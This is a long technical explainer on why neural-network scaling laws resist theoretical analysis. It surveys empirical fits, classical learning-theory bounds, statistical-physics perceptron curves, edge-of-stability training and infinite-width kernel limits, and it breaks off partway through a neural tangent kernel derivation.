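# Why neural-network scaling is hard to analyse theoretically, and the toy models used to approach it

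## What a scaling law says and what a theory of it must predict

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to three resources: training data, network size and computation. Over wide ranges, the error falls as a power of each resource, so regularly that developers can forecast the outcome of a large training run by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller ones. Nobody has a general theory that predicts how fast the error will fall for a given network and dataset. Theorists have instead solved toy models, which are learning problems simplified enough that the error can be calculated.

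### Loss and the learning curve

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(-2), or about 0.14, for the right token.

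The training loss is the average loss over the examples used in training. A network can lower it by memorising those examples, so researchers judge the network by its test loss, the average loss over new examples from the same source. Below, "loss" means test loss.

Four quantities recur: the number of training examples n, the number of parameters N, the number of training steps t, and the compute C, which counts arithmetic operations. The learning curve is the test loss as a function of n. Each point on it comes from a separate training run, completed on n examples, whereas the training curve follows a single run from step to step.

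### The power law and its exponent

The basic scaling law for data is

L = L_∞ + A·n^(-α_D)

Here L_∞ is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited data. In language, some of it is unavoidable because even a perfect predictor often can't predict the next word with certainty. The rest, L − L_∞, is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the scaling exponent α_D sets how fast it shrinks as the dataset grows. The loss follows laws of the same form for model size, training time and compute, with exponents α_N for model size and α_t for training time.

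Subtract the floor and take logarithms:

log(L − L_∞) = log A − α_D·log n

On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss plotted against the number of examples is a straight line of slope −α_D. If the irreducible loss is not subtracted, the line bends. For example, if L = 1 + 10·n^(-1/2), the loss falls from 2 to 1.1 as n grows from 100 to 10,000, but only from 1.1 to 1.01 as n grows to a million, although the reducible part shrinks tenfold both times.

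The exponent α_D determines how much more data is needed to reduce the reducible loss by a given factor. Multiplying the data by k multiplies this loss by k^(-α_D), so halving the loss requires k = 2^(1/α_D). This is 4 times the data when α_D = 1/2 and 1,024 times when α_D = 0.1.

### The empirical record

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published the first broad survey, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, in 2017. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of a dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. They found power laws in all four fields, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas the theory of the time suggested 0.5 or 1.

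In that survey, two quite different architectures for word-level language models had almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066, and changing the optimiser for character-level models shifted the curve without changing its slope much. This suggests that the exponent comes from the data. But it also depends on how error is measured. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 when an error meant a wrong first guess, and 0.49 when it meant that the right label was missing from the top five guesses.

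Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the work to transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law, with exponent 0.076 in model size, 0.095 in data and 0.050 in compute. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%. Each law held only while the other resources were plentiful; otherwise the scarce resource limited how far the loss fell. They had no explanation for these laws and called for a theory, a "statistical mechanics" underlying the "thermodynamics" they had measured.

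Their formulas had no floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put one in. From more than 400 transformers, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, they fitted a joint law in size and data:

L(N, n) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of natural text, in nats per token. The N term is the loss added by using a finite network, even a perfectly trained one, and the n term is the loss added by training on finitely many examples. The practical conclusion was that size and data should grow in equal proportion as compute grows. This led the group to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones, and the formula is now named after it.

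Hoffmann's exponents look three or four times as large as Kaplan's. Much of the gap is an effect of the floor. If the reducible loss follows a power law, the slope of the raw loss on logarithmic axes is

−α_D·(L − L_∞)/L

so an exponent of 0.36 looks like 0.09 when a quarter of the loss is reducible. The effect shows up within single datasets. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) the same runs give a compute exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are therefore not comparable.

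### How the fits stand in 2026

Scaling laws still include a floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law without one, fitted to small models in the public Pythia family of language models, underestimates the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats. Forecasts that include a floor can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how GPT-4's final loss was accurately predicted from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. In *Universal scaling law* (2026), Bu, Han and colleagues at Meta used models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The approach also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a fit to small particle-physics models predicts five later ones, at up to 113 times the compute, to within 1%.

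Hoffmann's fitted values have held up less well than the general shape of the law. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the original fitting routine had stopped too early. Their refit has a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37.

| Source | Loss against | Exponent | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word models | data | 0.066 | none |
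| Kaplan and colleagues | model size | 0.076 | none |
| | data | 0.095 | none |
| | compute | 0.050 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | model size | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| | data | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | model size | 0.35 | 1.82 |
| | data | 0.37 | 1.82 |

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula and the refit give nearly the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97 nats. They differ on how much of that loss more parameters and data could remove, which is about 0.25 nats in the original and 0.16 in the refit. Ordinary choices in the fitting can also change the law, as *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) points out, so a theorist testing a predicted exponent has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty.

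The joint formula also has a structural fault. It adds a size term to a data term, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated this interaction from a grid of 404 training runs and found that it is not zero. Growing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains add up to. Their replacement raises the sum to a power k:

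L(N, n) = (A/N^α + B/n^β)^k + L_∞

At k = 1 this is Hoffmann's law. Fitting k instead of fixing it at 1 cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on runs well beyond their own second grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the 404-run grid. Hoffmann's law is least accurate when model size and data are badly out of balance. It also becomes less accurate when extrapolated far. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) found that it describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but does clearly worse when fitted to the low-compute runs and tested on runs with 50 times the compute.

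### Features and their spectrum

Most toy models replace the network with something simpler, regression on fixed features. A feature is a quantity computed from the input, on which a prediction is based. For a flat, the floor area and the number of rooms are features. Regression on fixed features predicts, say, the price as a weighted sum,

prediction = w_1·φ_1(x) + w_2·φ_2(x) + …

where x is the input and each φ_i is one feature. Training adjusts only the weights w_i. A deep network, by contrast, computes features in its inner layers and changes them as it trains, which is a large part of what makes it hard to analyse.

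How fast the regression learns depends on how the features vary across the data. Rescale floor area and room count so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.8. Their covariance matrix is then

[ 1  0.8 ]
[ 0.8  1 ]

Its eigenvectors, the directions along which the data vary independently of each other, are the sum of the two features and their difference. The sum measures a flat's overall size, and the difference separates flats with a few large rooms from flats with many small ones. The eigenvalues, 1.8 and 0.2, are the variances along these directions, so flats differ much more in size than in layout. The ordered list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

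Gradient descent, the standard training method, multiplies the error in the weight along direction i by about 1 − ηλ_i at each step, where λ_i is the eigenvalue and η the step size. With small steps, the weight on layout takes 9 times as long to learn as the weight on size, because 1.8/0.2 = 9. If the prices are noisy, estimating the layout weight to the same precision also takes 9 times as many flats. The effect on the regression's error depends on the target. If price depends on size alone, the regression is good almost at once, but if buyers pay a premium for large rooms, part of the price depends on layout, and the error takes longer to fall.

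With thousands of features, the spectrum becomes a long tail, which toy models usually take to be a power law, λ_i proportional to i^(-a). The target power, which is the part of the target's variance along direction i, follows a second power law, i^(-b). According to Li and Maddison, the loss of such a regression falls as a power law in N and in n, and for large N and n it takes the form of Hoffmann's formula, apart from a term for the noise of training on small batches. The exponents depend only on a and b.

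### Four demands on a theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training is taking shape. Among other things, they want it to start from first principles, make predictions that experiments can check, and state its limits. They list predicting scaling laws as a problem that is still open. Applied to scaling laws, their criteria become four demands.

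1. Derive the power-law form. Models with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data will not do, as Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, explains. After n tosses one knows the bias of a coin to within about 1/√n, and the squared error shrinks as 1/n; nearly every finite model behaves in the same way. Measured exponents are mostly below 1/2, which led him to conjecture that an explanation needs data of unbounded complexity. There is a catch. Many toy models assume a power law in the data, such as the spectrum above, and get one out in the loss. Such a derivation is worth more when someone can measure the assumed law separately.

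2. Predict the exponent before training. Between the ends of Hestness's range, 0.35 and 0.07, the price of halving the reducible loss goes from about 7 times the data to about 20,000 times. Extrapolation from small runs does not meet this demand, however accurate it is, since the small runs supply the exponent. A theory would have to compute it from properties of the dataset and the network. The general results that Hoffmann and colleagues cite in support of their formula suggest 1/2 for both terms, against fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28.

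3. Cover data, size and time together. When a run uses each example only once, n grows in step with t, and Hutter notes that the curves for data and for time are then rescaled copies of each other. Model size has no such shortcut. A theory must also say which resource is the bottleneck, and the interaction that Videau and colleagues measured rules out simply adding up separate results for N and n.

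4. Say where the law stops. Hestness and colleagues sketched a learning curve with a flat start, where the data are too few to beat guessing, then the power law, then a second flat stretch at the irreducible loss. Kaplan's laws contain their own end point. Under his recipe for spending compute, data grew only as about C^0.26, so the data law allowed the loss to fall no faster than about C^(-0.03), while the compute law had it falling as C^(-0.05). The two lines cross at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the laws must fail there or earlier. Gentler departures come sooner: Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs and got three different slopes.

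## Why existing learning theory could not explain deep networks, up to 2019

The theory that led researchers to expect data exponents of 1/2 or 1 was well tested and is correct for the models statisticians had in mind. Deep networks differ from those models in several ways, and it took separate results, some after 2019, to show where each assumption fails.

### Models with a fixed number of parameters

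Both exponents follow from the central limit theorem. The average of n independent measurements misses the true mean by about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of a single measurement. Fitting a model with a fixed number of parameters N is much like taking N such averages, so each fitted parameter misses its best value w* by some δ of order 1/√n. The cost of this miss depends on the shape of the loss near w*. For one parameter,

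L(w* + δ) = L(w*) + L'(w*)·δ + ½·L''(w*)·δ² + …

The slope L'(w*) is zero because w* is the minimum, so the excess loss is of order δ², which is 1/n. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy. Absolute error has a kink at its minimum, so its excess loss is proportional to δ and falls as n^(-1/2). Hutter therefore expects one of these two exponents from nearly every finite model when there are more examples than parameters.

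A larger model does not explain why loss falls so slowly with more data. For a well-behaved model with N parameters, trained with cross-entropy on n examples, each parameter adds about 1/(2n) nats of excess loss, for a total of N/(2n). Increasing N raises the excess loss but does not change the proportion removed by adding data. Once n is much larger than N, ten times the data therefore removes nine tenths of the excess loss for any fixed N, whereas with Hoffmann's fitted exponent of 0.28 it removes slightly less than half.

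The measured exponents are consistent with the central limit theorem, but they imply that deep networks operate outside the conditions under which the theorem determines the exponent. Many networks have more parameters than examples, and experimenters tend to enlarge the network as the dataset grows, as Hestness and colleagues did.

The worst-case theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in 1971 leads to the same two numbers. It assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed, and its measure of complexity is the VC dimension V, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, V is 3. Ignoring logarithms, the error is at most about V/n if the class contains the target function, and otherwise at most about √(V/n) above the best error the class can reach. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues note in *Rigorous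 Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that nobody can improve much on these bounds without assuming something about the distribution, because every class has some distribution on which learning is that slow.

The 1/n bound has a short proof when the class of functions is finite. A function with error rate ε classifies all n random examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^n, or roughly e^(-εn). If the class contains M functions, the expected number that have an error rate of at least ε and still fit all the examples is at most M·e^(-εn), which becomes small once ε is a little above (ln M)/n. Any function that fits the training data perfectly therefore has an error rate of at most about (ln M)/n. A model with N parameters of one bit each has M = 2^N, so the bound is 0.69·N/n. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this bound is informative only when n is greater than 0.69·N.

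### Smoothness alone

Another approach drops the fixed list of parameters and assumes only that the target function is smooth. Cut a d-dimensional input space into cubes of side h, and in each cube predict the average label of the examples that fall there. If the target's slope is bounded, the target varies by an amount of order h within a cube, which adds a squared error of order h². Each cube holds about n·h^d examples, so noise in the labels adds about 1/(n·h^d). Smaller cubes lower the h² term and raise the noise term. The best compromise makes them equal:

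h² = 1/(n·h^d), so h = n^(-1/(2+d)), and the squared error is of order n^(-2/(2+d))

If the target has s bounded derivatives, fitting a polynomial in each cube instead of an average makes the squared error fall as n^(-2s/(2s+d)). Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that no method achieves a faster rate on all functions of that smoothness.

This is a power law whose exponent can be arbitrarily small, and for images it is far too small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With s = 1 and d = 3,072, the exponent is 2/3,074, or about 0.00065, so halving the error takes 2^1537 times as many examples, a number with 463 digits. An exponent of 0.3 in that many dimensions would require a target with about 660 bounded derivatives.

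The same problem applies to model size. Hutter recalls an older result from approximation theory: a grid with spacing ε in d dimensions has N = (1/ε)^d points, so a model that stores one value per grid point has an error proportional to N^(-1/d). If the target function has k bounded derivatives, the error can fall as N^(-k/d), and no reasonable model does better without further assumptions. For the small colour image (d = 3072) and one derivative, halving the error would take 2^3072 times as many parameters.

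Stone's rate describes the hardest smooth functions, and recognising a cat from 3,072 input variables is presumably easier than that. Networks must be using some structure in the data beyond smoothness. One candidate, which later theories of scaling took up, is that natural images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. With s = 1, an exponent of 0.3 corresponds to a dimension d between four and five.

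### Average-case curves from statistical physics

From the late 1980s, a group of physicists calculated the typical learning curve of one particular problem instead of seeking guarantees for every possible problem. Their standard example was the perceptron, a one-layer network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its N inputs. In the usual setup, described in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025), the inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers and a "teacher" perceptron with random weights supplies the labels. A "student" perceptron of the same form has to recover the teacher's weights from n labelled examples. Student and teacher disagree on a new input with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors, so this angle alone determines the test error.

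The calculation becomes exact as the number of examples n and the number of weights N both go to infinity with n/N fixed. In the cases studied, the curve depends on the number of examples per weight. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that n generally has to grow in proportion to N to reduce the error noticeably. For networks with continuously varying weights and smooth activation functions, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of n. In Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung's *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, the power is 1, which is again the central limit value.

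Networks with discrete weights can behave very differently. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1. Haussler and colleagues showed rigorously what happens by counting. Students that differ from the teacher in 20.6% of their weights have an error rate of 0.3, and there are about e^(0.509·N) of them. Each classifies n examples correctly with probability 0.7^n, or e^(-0.357·n). The expected number that fit all the data is therefore

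e^(0.509·N − 0.357·n)

With n = N, this is e^(0.152·N), an enormous number of wrong students. With n = 1.5·N, it is e^(-0.026·N), which approaches zero as N grows. The same calculation works for every other error rate. The last wrong students to disappear have an error rate of about a quarter, and they disappear when n reaches 1.448·N. After that, only the teacher's own weights fit the data, so the bound on the error drops from about 0.25 to zero. A less rigorous calculation from physics puts the jump at 1.245·N, and exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights agree with it. The worst-case bounds would require about N^(3/2) examples.

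How quickly the error falls depends on the target rule as well as the model. Haussler and colleagues also analysed rules of the form "these particular switches are all on", with N switches set at random. If the true rule counts every case as positive, about log₂N examples are enough to find it, but if it counts no case as positive, the error declines only gradually, even though the class of rules and the inputs are the same. A theory that describes a problem by its VC dimension alone cannot explain this difference.

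These calculations came much closer to what a theory of scaling needs, since they produced whole learning curves rather than upper bounds. But the theorist had to know the input distribution, and the network usually had only one layer. The calculations also treated the trained student as a random draw from the probability distribution over weights that a noisy training process would settle into after a very long time, rather than following gradient descent step by step. The simpler approximations worked well when the student could copy the teacher exactly, but Seung and colleagues found that they generally gave the wrong shape of curve when it could not, as is surely the case for a network that learns from photographs. The exact results relied on the replica method, which computes the average of Z^k for whole numbers k and then extends the formula to k = 0. This involves exchanging two limits,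 and Haussler and colleagues point out that no one had rigorously justified the exchange.

### Bounds that grow empty

Most theorists who worked on deep networks in the 2010s started from worst-case learning theory and its main tool, uniform convergence. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training error and test error for all functions in a class at once. It therefore covers whichever function training produces, so theorists don't have to analyse the training itself.

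The counting bound works well if the class is small. One of the networks in the experiments below, a small version of the image classifier Inception, has 1,649,402 parameters and learns from 50,000 images. Even if each parameter takes only one bit, the bound on the error rate is 23, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Such cases had been known for a long time. Haussler and colleagues mention experiments on handwritten digits in which networks did well with considerably fewer training examples than weights. They also report Vapnik's conjecture that gradient-based training may reach only a small part of the functions a network could represent, which would make the effective dimension much lower than the parameter count. If so, the theory could still account for these results.

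Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can fit in practice. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with a random one, so a network could lower its training error only by memorising the labels. They did not change the architecture, the optimiser or its settings. The table gives the results without data augmentation or weight decay, two standard methods of discouraging memorisation.

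| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | true | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | true | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| | random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

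The two Inception runs in the table share an architecture, a training method, a set of images and a number of examples. The gap between training and test accuracy is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. A bound that depends only on what the runs share must allow for a 90-point gap, so it is too loose to explain the 14-point gap. This rules out bounds based on the VC dimension or on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Rademacher complexity is close to 1 for these networks, where 1 means a perfect fit. Uniform stability, the largest change that swapping one training example can cause, fails for a similar reason, because its definition does not depend on the labels.

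Memorising takes surprisingly few parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. They first project the inputs onto a line, using d weights to choose a direction that sends them to n different positions. They then use n thresholds to place one hidden unit just to the left of each position, where the unit's output starts to rise from zero. Finally, they work from left to right, choosing each of the n output weights to fit the next label. Each unit is zero at all earlier positions, so adding it doesn't change the labels already fitted.

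Zhang and colleagues also tested whether explicit limits on memorisation explain why real networks work. Cropping the images at random and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, which leaves most of its success unexplained. They also raised the possibility that the training algorithm keeps the weights small without an explicit penalty. In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data. But the size (norm) of the weights was a poor guide to test error. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a kernel method (a predictor that is linear in a fixed set of features) had a test error of 1.2%. Better preprocessing of the images halved the error, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

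Over the next few years theorists nonetheless derived many bounds of this kind by restricting the class to functions that training reaches, such as networks whose weights stay near their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how such bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on subsets of MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell as n^(-0.43), but the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' norms, another common ingredient of the bounds, grew in proportion to n. As a result, the bounds they computed rose at least as fast as n^0.68. A bound that rises as the error falls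 is worse for explaining a learning curve than one that is merely too large. The bounds behaved better when the network trained on larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then built an example in which no refinement of the class can help. It is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, equal to 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has a noise part, a random Gaussian vector with D coordinates and a squared length of about 32, where D is much larger than n. Training starts from zero weights and adds y times the input for each example. The classifier's output multiplied by the true label, which should be positive, is then roughly

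- 4 on a new input, give or take 32·√(n/D)
- 4 + 32 = 36 on a training example, because the weights contain that example's own noise vector
- 4 − 32 = −28 on a training example with the sign of its noise part reversed

With D = 1,000·n, the spread on new inputs is about 1, so a mistake requires a deviation of at least four standard deviations, which is rare. Yet reversing the noise in every training example makes the classifier get them all wrong. This reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires the gap between test error and error on the sample to be small for every classifier that training produces, on every typical sample. For this classifier and the reversed set, the gap is nearly 1. The definition permits discarding a small fraction of unusual samples, but the same samples must be discarded for all classifiers.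 Since every sample is the reverse of another, some reversed pairs always remain. So even the tightest uniform bound, covering only the classifiers that training finds, is at least 1 − ε when the true test error is ε.

They found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell as n^(-0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network misclassified all of the moved points. They interpret this to mean that gradient descent finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points, where random test points almost never fall.

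Nagarajan and Kolter's result covers only two-sided bounds on the gap between training and test error, which are the kind existing methods prove. They also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the result does not contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. Learnability requires success on every distribution, whereas the puzzle of deep learning concerns one algorithm on one distribution, so a theory of it has to analyse the training.

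### Training without convexity

Gradient descent is easy to analyse for regression on fixed features, because the loss is quadratic and the error shrinks independently along each eigenvector. Even when the loss is not quadratic, convexity (any straight line between two points on the loss surface lies on or above the surface) gives general results. Hutter notes that most stochastic optimisation methods then have errors that fall as t^(-1/2) or t^(-1).

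The loss can be non-convex even in a network with only two layers. Suppose a network has one input and two weights, its output is w₁·w₂·x, and the target is x. For x = 1 the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but ½ at the point halfway between them, (0, 0). Each weight also affects how the other is trained. The gradient for w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂, so how fast w₁ changes depends on the current value of w₂. In a deep network, each weight's gradient depends in this way on weights in all the other layers.

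Training a neural network is intractable in the worst case. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with only two hidden units and one output unit, each of which switches on when its weighted input passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any choice of weights fits a given training set is NP-complete, so no efficient method works for every training set unless P = NP. Their proof uses specially constructed data and a network with no spare units. Large networks trained on ordinary data show no sign of this difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues found that they fit even random labels easily. Because training is hard in the worst case, an explanation of why it succeeds in practice has to use some property of the data or of the network's size.

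Ordinary training also breaks a more basic assumption, that the curvature of the loss stays small enough for the step size η. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηa, where the curvature a takes the place of the eigenvalue. If a is 20 and η is 0.09, the factor is −0.8 and the error shrinks. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the error grows without limit. The boundary is at a = 2/η. In many dimensions, the largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether the error grows. The usual convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

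Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while they trained networks with the full dataset at every step. It rose until it reached the limit of 2/η, then hovered at or just above it. The loss went up and down from one step to the next but fell over longer periods. They found this in fully connected and convolutional networks, with several activation functions and two kinds of loss, and in a small transformer that modelled text. When they cut the step size during training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

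Small steps can keep training below the limit, but they make it much slower. Cohen and colleagues calculated how much slower for a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a step size that was always stable would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps, whereas it took 329 at a step size of 0.16. Proofs that assume a stable step size therefore cover a way of training that is about 50 times slower than one that works well.

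A quadratic approximation of the loss also fails at the edge of stability, because gradient descent on the approximation would diverge while the real network keeps improving. This failure matters for scaling because the simplest way to predict a training curve is to add up independent decays along fixed directions, but in this regime the curvatures change and the directions interact. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why the sharpness rises, but they found that it rises less in wider networks. It does not rise at all in the limit of infinite width, under a suitable scaling of the weights.

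Their precise results apply to training on the full dataset. With the small random batches that nearly everyone uses, the sharpness does not settle at a value anyone can calculate from the step size, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. Two later papers made real progress on the full-batch case, though neither yields a scaling exponent. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why its sharpness ends up close to 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) replaces the discrete steps with smooth equations, including one for the size of the oscillation, and their solution closely follows gradient descent on a convolutional network.

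### Moving features, unknown data and the order of limits

Three further obstacles would remain even if training were fully understood.

A theory of fixed features calculates the learning curve from a spectrum, but that spectrum changes during training because the network's features change. Some theories track this change, but *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) describes them as mathematically cumbersome and often limited to shallow networks.

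Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or English text, whereas the physicists could write the distribution of their data in one line. A theorist must therefore either measure some summary of the data, such as a spectrum, or invent an artificial dataset and hope it resembles the real one in the respects that matter.

Calculations become tractable when the number of training examples n, the number of weights N or the training time t goes to infinity, but the answer can depend on the order in which the limits are taken. In the teacher–student perceptron, if N goes to infinity at fixed n, the student does no better than chance. If n goes to infinity at fixed N, the student recovers the teacher's weights. Results from one limit may therefore be a poor guide to a large network trained on a large but finite dataset.

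These obstacles remain even though researchers have complete access to the system. Simon and colleagues emphasise that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, which is more than is possible in most sciences. They see the central difficulty as complexity rather than opacity. The equations of training are known, but they are nonlinear, they couple a vast number of variables, and their solutions depend in subtle ways on settings such as the step size. Rubin and colleagues conclude that there are so many details that a theory is unlikely to account for all of them and still predict anything. A theorist has to leave most of them out, but the simplifications can be tested. If a model assumes that the features barely change during training, for example, anyone can train a real network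 and measure how much they change.

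## Infinitely wide networks treated as kernel methods, 2018 to 2021

Neural networks become easier to analyse in the limit of infinite width, even though widening a network adds weights. Sums over hidden units turn into averages, random fluctuations vanish, and under the usual scaling of the weights the network's features stay fixed during training. The network then behaves as a kernel method, and theorists can calculate its whole learning curve.

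### Random networks before training

In 1996 Radford Neal studied a network with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ_j r_j·σ(w_j·x)

where m is the width (the number of hidden units), w_j holds the weights into unit j, r_j is the weight out of it, and σ is the activation function. All weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit contributes an independent random term, so by the central limit theorem the output at any input becomes Gaussian as m grows. The factor 1/√m keeps its variance fixed.

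The outputs at several inputs are jointly Gaussian too. An infinitely wide random network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is fully specified by its mean and the covariance between any two inputs. Here the mean is zero and the covariance is

Σ(x, x') = average of σ(w·x)·σ(w·x') over random w

Σ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that the infinitely wide network performs kernel regression with Σ if training adjusts only the output weights r_j, whereas ordinary training changes every layer. By 2019 several groups had extended Neal's result to deep and convolutional networks.

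### Linearising the network

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that describes training when all the weights move. Let θ be the list of the network's N parameters and θ⁰ their starting values. If training moves them only slightly, a first-order expansion is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ⁰) + Σ_p (θ_p − θ⁰_p)·∂f(x; θ⁰)/∂θ_p

The right-hand side is nonlinear in the input x but linear in the parameters, so it is a regression on fixed features. Each parameter supplies one feature, the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, multiplies the features of two inputs and adds up the products:

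K(x, x') = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · ∂f(x')/∂θ_p

K is large when a parameter change that raises the output at x also raises it at x'.

Now train on the squared loss ½·Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)² by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps:

dθ_p/dt = −Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)·∂f(x_j)/∂θ_p

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · dθ_p/dt, which is

df(x)/dt = −Σ_j K(x, x_j)·(f(x_j) − y_j)

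This equation is exact for a network of any width, provided K uses the current parameters. It is hard to solve because K changes as the parameters do. If K stayed constant, the equation would be linear. Write u for the predictions on the n training examples, y for their labels and H for the n-by-n matrix of values K(x_i, x_j). Then

du/dt = −H·(u − y), so u(t) − y = e^(−Ht)·(u(0) − y)

The error along each eigenvector of H decays exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero, and the non-convexity of the loss in the parameters no longer matters. A network whose outputs start at zero ends with the prediction

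f(x) = k(x)·H^(-1)·y

where k(x) lists the values K(x, x_j). This is kernel regression without a penalty on the weights.

### Why the kernel stays put

A small example shows why K is nearly constant in a wide network. Take Neal's network, remove the activation function, and train it on the single input x = 1 with target 1. The output is f = (1/√m)·Σ_j r_j·w_j. For m = 1 this is the two-weight network w₁·w₂, whose loss is not convex. The NTK is

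K = (1/m)·Σ_j (r_j² + w_j²)

At the start, K is an average of m random numbers with mean 2, so it equals 2, give or take 2/√m. Differentiating K and inserting the gradient flow for r_j and w_j gives

dK/dt = −(4/m)·f·(f − 1)

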